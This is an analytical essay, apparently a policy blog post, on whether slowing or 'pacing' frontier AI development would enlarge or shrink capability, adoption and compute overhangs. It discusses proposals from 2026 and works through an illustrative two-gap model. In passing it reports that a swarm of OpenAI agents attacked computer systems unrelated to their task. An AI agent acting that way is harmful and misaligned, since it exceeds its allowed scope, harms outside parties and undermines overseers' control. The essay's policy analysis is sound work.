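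The time people spend checking a model's work limits how much of its ability they can use. If a model does a job that would take a person ten hours, but checking the result takes six, it saves only four hours. Better displays or more skilful users might cut the checking to three hours, which would let people use more of the model's ability. They can use the rest only when the model makes fewer mistakes or when they can safely check less.

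## Would slowing AI development enlarge an overhang or shrink it?

In 2023, opponents of a pause warned that slowing AI development would build up an overhang of chips and methods that developers could not yet use for larger training runs. In September 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that slowing it would reduce several overhangs, by which he meant surpluses that build up when models improve very quickly. Both can be right because they were writing about different surpluses.

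### The proposal to "pace the frontier"

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took pacing to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability.

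Many supporters did not want a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean W. Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, as having in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A slowdown could still be faster than today's rate because the signatories expected AI to take over AI research and speed it up enormously. The same post quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who predicted that improvements that had taken three to six months would then arrive at least every 24 hours. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, but says pacing seems different because it means choosing a speed.

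In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

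Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He did not use the word "overhang" when he gave these reasons, listed the three steps, or introduced the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published on 30 November. There he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI.

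### Thompson's commercial reading

Thompson rejected the philosophy behind the most alarming forecasts and preferred to trust people to work things out as they went along. He believed Amodei's concern about safety was sincere, but argued that pacing AI development would also solve several business problems for the leading laboratories. He called these problems "overhangs that have formed by virtue of how rapidly models are improving", and slower improvement would reduce them.

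He began with the "capability overhang" and his own experience with harnesses, also called scaffolds. Six months earlier, he had argued that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 became dramatically more useful because of changes to the Claude Code harness, not the model's release itself. He had concluded that companies that build both the model and the harness would earn most of the profits. He was no longer so sure, because he had since built a harness himself and found it very difficult but possible. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had also told him that the company used a single harness for its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

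A laboratory might welcome a slower pace because it needs time to fit a product's harness to a model, and a new model can make part of that work obsolete. Anthropic, for example, deleted most of Claude Code's standing instructions after releasing Opus 5. With more time between models, the laboratory's product could catch up, but competitors' products could too. If Microsoft can build a good harness for any model, a slowdown would also give it time to win customers from the laboratories, so they wouldn't necessarily benefit overall.

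Other commentators also thought slowing down made commercial sense. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch". Rao (2026) made a similar point in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is ...".

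### What a moratorium would leave alone

In June 2026, a supporter of moratoriums on new data centres had made a prediction much like Thompson's, but found it less comforting than Thompson did. The supporter divides an AI system's capability into six layers. The first three are the initial training, the further training that makes a model usable, and the computation the model uses to answer. The other three are the harness, the prompts and stored instructions, and the digital surroundings, such as databases and testing tools that agents can use easily.

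A moratorium limits the first three layers because they need a lot of computing power. The other layers are mostly text files, simple programs and ideas, which governments can hardly control. Testing a new harness takes some computing power, but far less than training a new model.

Early evidence suggests that instruction files written by people raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. Reliable checking can help even more. If a model succeeds half the time and a test can identify the failures, a second attempt raises the success rate to 75 per cent, provided the attempts fail independently. Only half the tasks need a second attempt, so the average cost rises by only half. This works well for code that can be tested, but it may not help with a business plan, because the user may have no reliable way to tell which of two plans is better.

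The supporter guessed that such improvements might make a fixed model two or three times as capable in effect, but not ten times. The largest gains may come first, a shortage of chips would slow testing, and large teams of agents may not work well until the models themselves get better.

Thompson and the supporter of moratoriums therefore both expected people to get more out of existing models while new ones came more slowly. Thompson saw this as a benefit to the laboratories. The supporter warned that AI could soon do more economically useful work than large parts of the population, even if a moratorium worked as intended.

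### An illustration with two gaps

A small model shows how a slowdown can enlarge one overhang and shrink another. The numbers are invented. Let *I* be the level of AI that the available chips, methods and money would allow, *C* the level of the current models, and *U* the level at which people use them. Then

input gap = I − C

adoption gap = C − U

The input gap is close to what "overhang" meant in the 2023 case against a pause. OpenAI and Mollick call the adoption gap a capability overhang.

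Suppose *I* is 120, *C* is 100 and *U* is 40. Developers then freeze *C* for two years. Chips and methods keep improving, so *I* rises to 140, and people learn to use the existing models better, so *U* rises to 60. The last row of the table gives the result if developers don't slow down and *C* also rises by 20.

| | I | C | U | Input gap | Adoption gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
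| After two years with a freeze | 140 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| After two years without one | 140 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The freeze doubles the input gap and cuts the adoption gap by a third. The distance between *U* and *I* is 80 in every row, so in this example the freeze only moves part of the surplus from the adoption gap to the input gap.

The smaller adoption gap may not last. If developers quickly raise *C* to 120 when the freeze ends, the gap returns to 60, as if there had been no freeze. If they use everything that has built up and raise *C* to 140, the gap grows to 80, larger than at the start. Jeffrey Heninger described this danger for AI Impacts in 2023, writing that society might lag behind for some time after a burst of progress. The gap stays at 40 only if *C* then rises no faster than *U*. Thompson's argument therefore fits a lasting change of pace better than a short pause.

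The example assumes that inputs keep growing during the freeze, and that people learn to use old models as quickly as they would have learned to use new ones. The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. If people hold back mainly because the models make too many mistakes, *U* might reach only 50 during the freeze, and the adoption gap would shrink to 50. If product teams work faster when the model stays the same, *U* might reach 70, and the gap would shrink to 30.

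It also matters whether one counts a better harness toward *U* or *C*. In the table, a better harness is better use of the same model, so it raises *U*. The supporter of moratoriums counted it as part of what an AI system can do, which would raise *C* even though nobody had trained a new model. Two observers of the same software could therefore disagree about whether AI progress had stopped.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* splits the input side further, into overhangs of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It concludes that if powerful AI is close, developers can reduce one of these only by increasing the others. A pause in work on software efficiency could therefore make the fastest possible takeoff considerably faster, partly because more hardware would be available to run AI researchers when the takeoff began.

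### Would the inputs keep growing?

The input gap grows only if *I* rises faster than *C*. In the summer of 2026 there was good reason to expect this, at least for a while. Hammond pointed out that recent gains had mostly come from further training on older clusters, while companies were about to switch on, or were still building, clusters with orders of magnitude more computing power. If the companies had slowed model development that summer, most of those machines would probably have arrived anyway.

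Over a longer period the assumption is less safe, because companies that can't use more chips for training may order fewer. Critics of the overhang argument had made the same point about a pause. A six-month slowdown would leave most construction plans in place, but a six-year one would probably change them a great deal.

A slowdown can also begin with the inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of those tasks also grows half as fast. If it had been doubling every six months, it would now double every twelve. This result requires methods to improve more slowly too, since otherwise their contribution would continue at the old rate. In this case *I* and *C* slow down together, so the input gap need not grow, and users still gain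 time to catch up.

If a government limits only the size of training runs, it can keep the input gap from growing by raising the limit as fast as the inputs grow. One suggestion is to raise it slightly faster than Moore's law. That would keep up with better chips, but the limit would have to rise even faster to keep up with better methods too, and a faster-rising limit would do less to slow AI development.

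Some of the proposals from autumn 2026 would have allowed developers to catch up almost completely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considered a company that delays a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks but continues its research. In his forecasting model, this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. About 95 per cent of the delay would be made up. This is a forecast, but it matches what opponents of a pause expected in 2023 from a policy that held back only training. The catch-up would be small in absolute terms because the delay is only six weeks.

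A waiting period would have a larger effect because it would slow the research itself, so *I* would also rise more slowly. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland estimated that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

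### Who gets the computing power?

The adoption gap also depends on what companies do with the chips they take away from capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that companies move most of the chips used for capabilities research to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, the share of chips used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They roughly estimated that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

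Customers in the example get about 2.7 times as much computing power. They would probably use it, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). People's habits may explain part of the adoption gap, but a shortage of chips seems to contribute too. Under this plan, *C* would rise more slowly and *U* would rise faster.

The plan would also create a compute overhang in the 2023 sense. A company that returned to its old allocation would immediately have more than three times as much computing power for research, without buying any chips. It might hesitate to do so, because it would have to take that power away from paying customers. The company would also have run fewer experiments while following the plan, so its methods would probably have improved less than without it.

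*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, so *C* rises on schedule while customers have less computing power to use, which would tend to widen the adoption gap. But if the company moves the computing power early, the risk of catastrophe falls substantially, from 75 per cent to 51 per cent or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. Also taking computing power from capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point under the best of the rules Gan tested. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves, but they suggest that reducing the adoption gap can conflict with reducing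 the danger.

Rules about which models a company may use would have different effects again. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag that allows companies to do AI research only with models that are, say, six months old. If the lag applies only inside the company, customers can use the newest model while the company's researchers use an older one. If it applies to customers as well, *C* splits in two, because the best existing model is better than the best one outsiders may use. Suppose the first is at 120 and the second at 100. The company has already trained the better model, so it can release it the day the rule ends, and the second figure can rise by 20 points at once.
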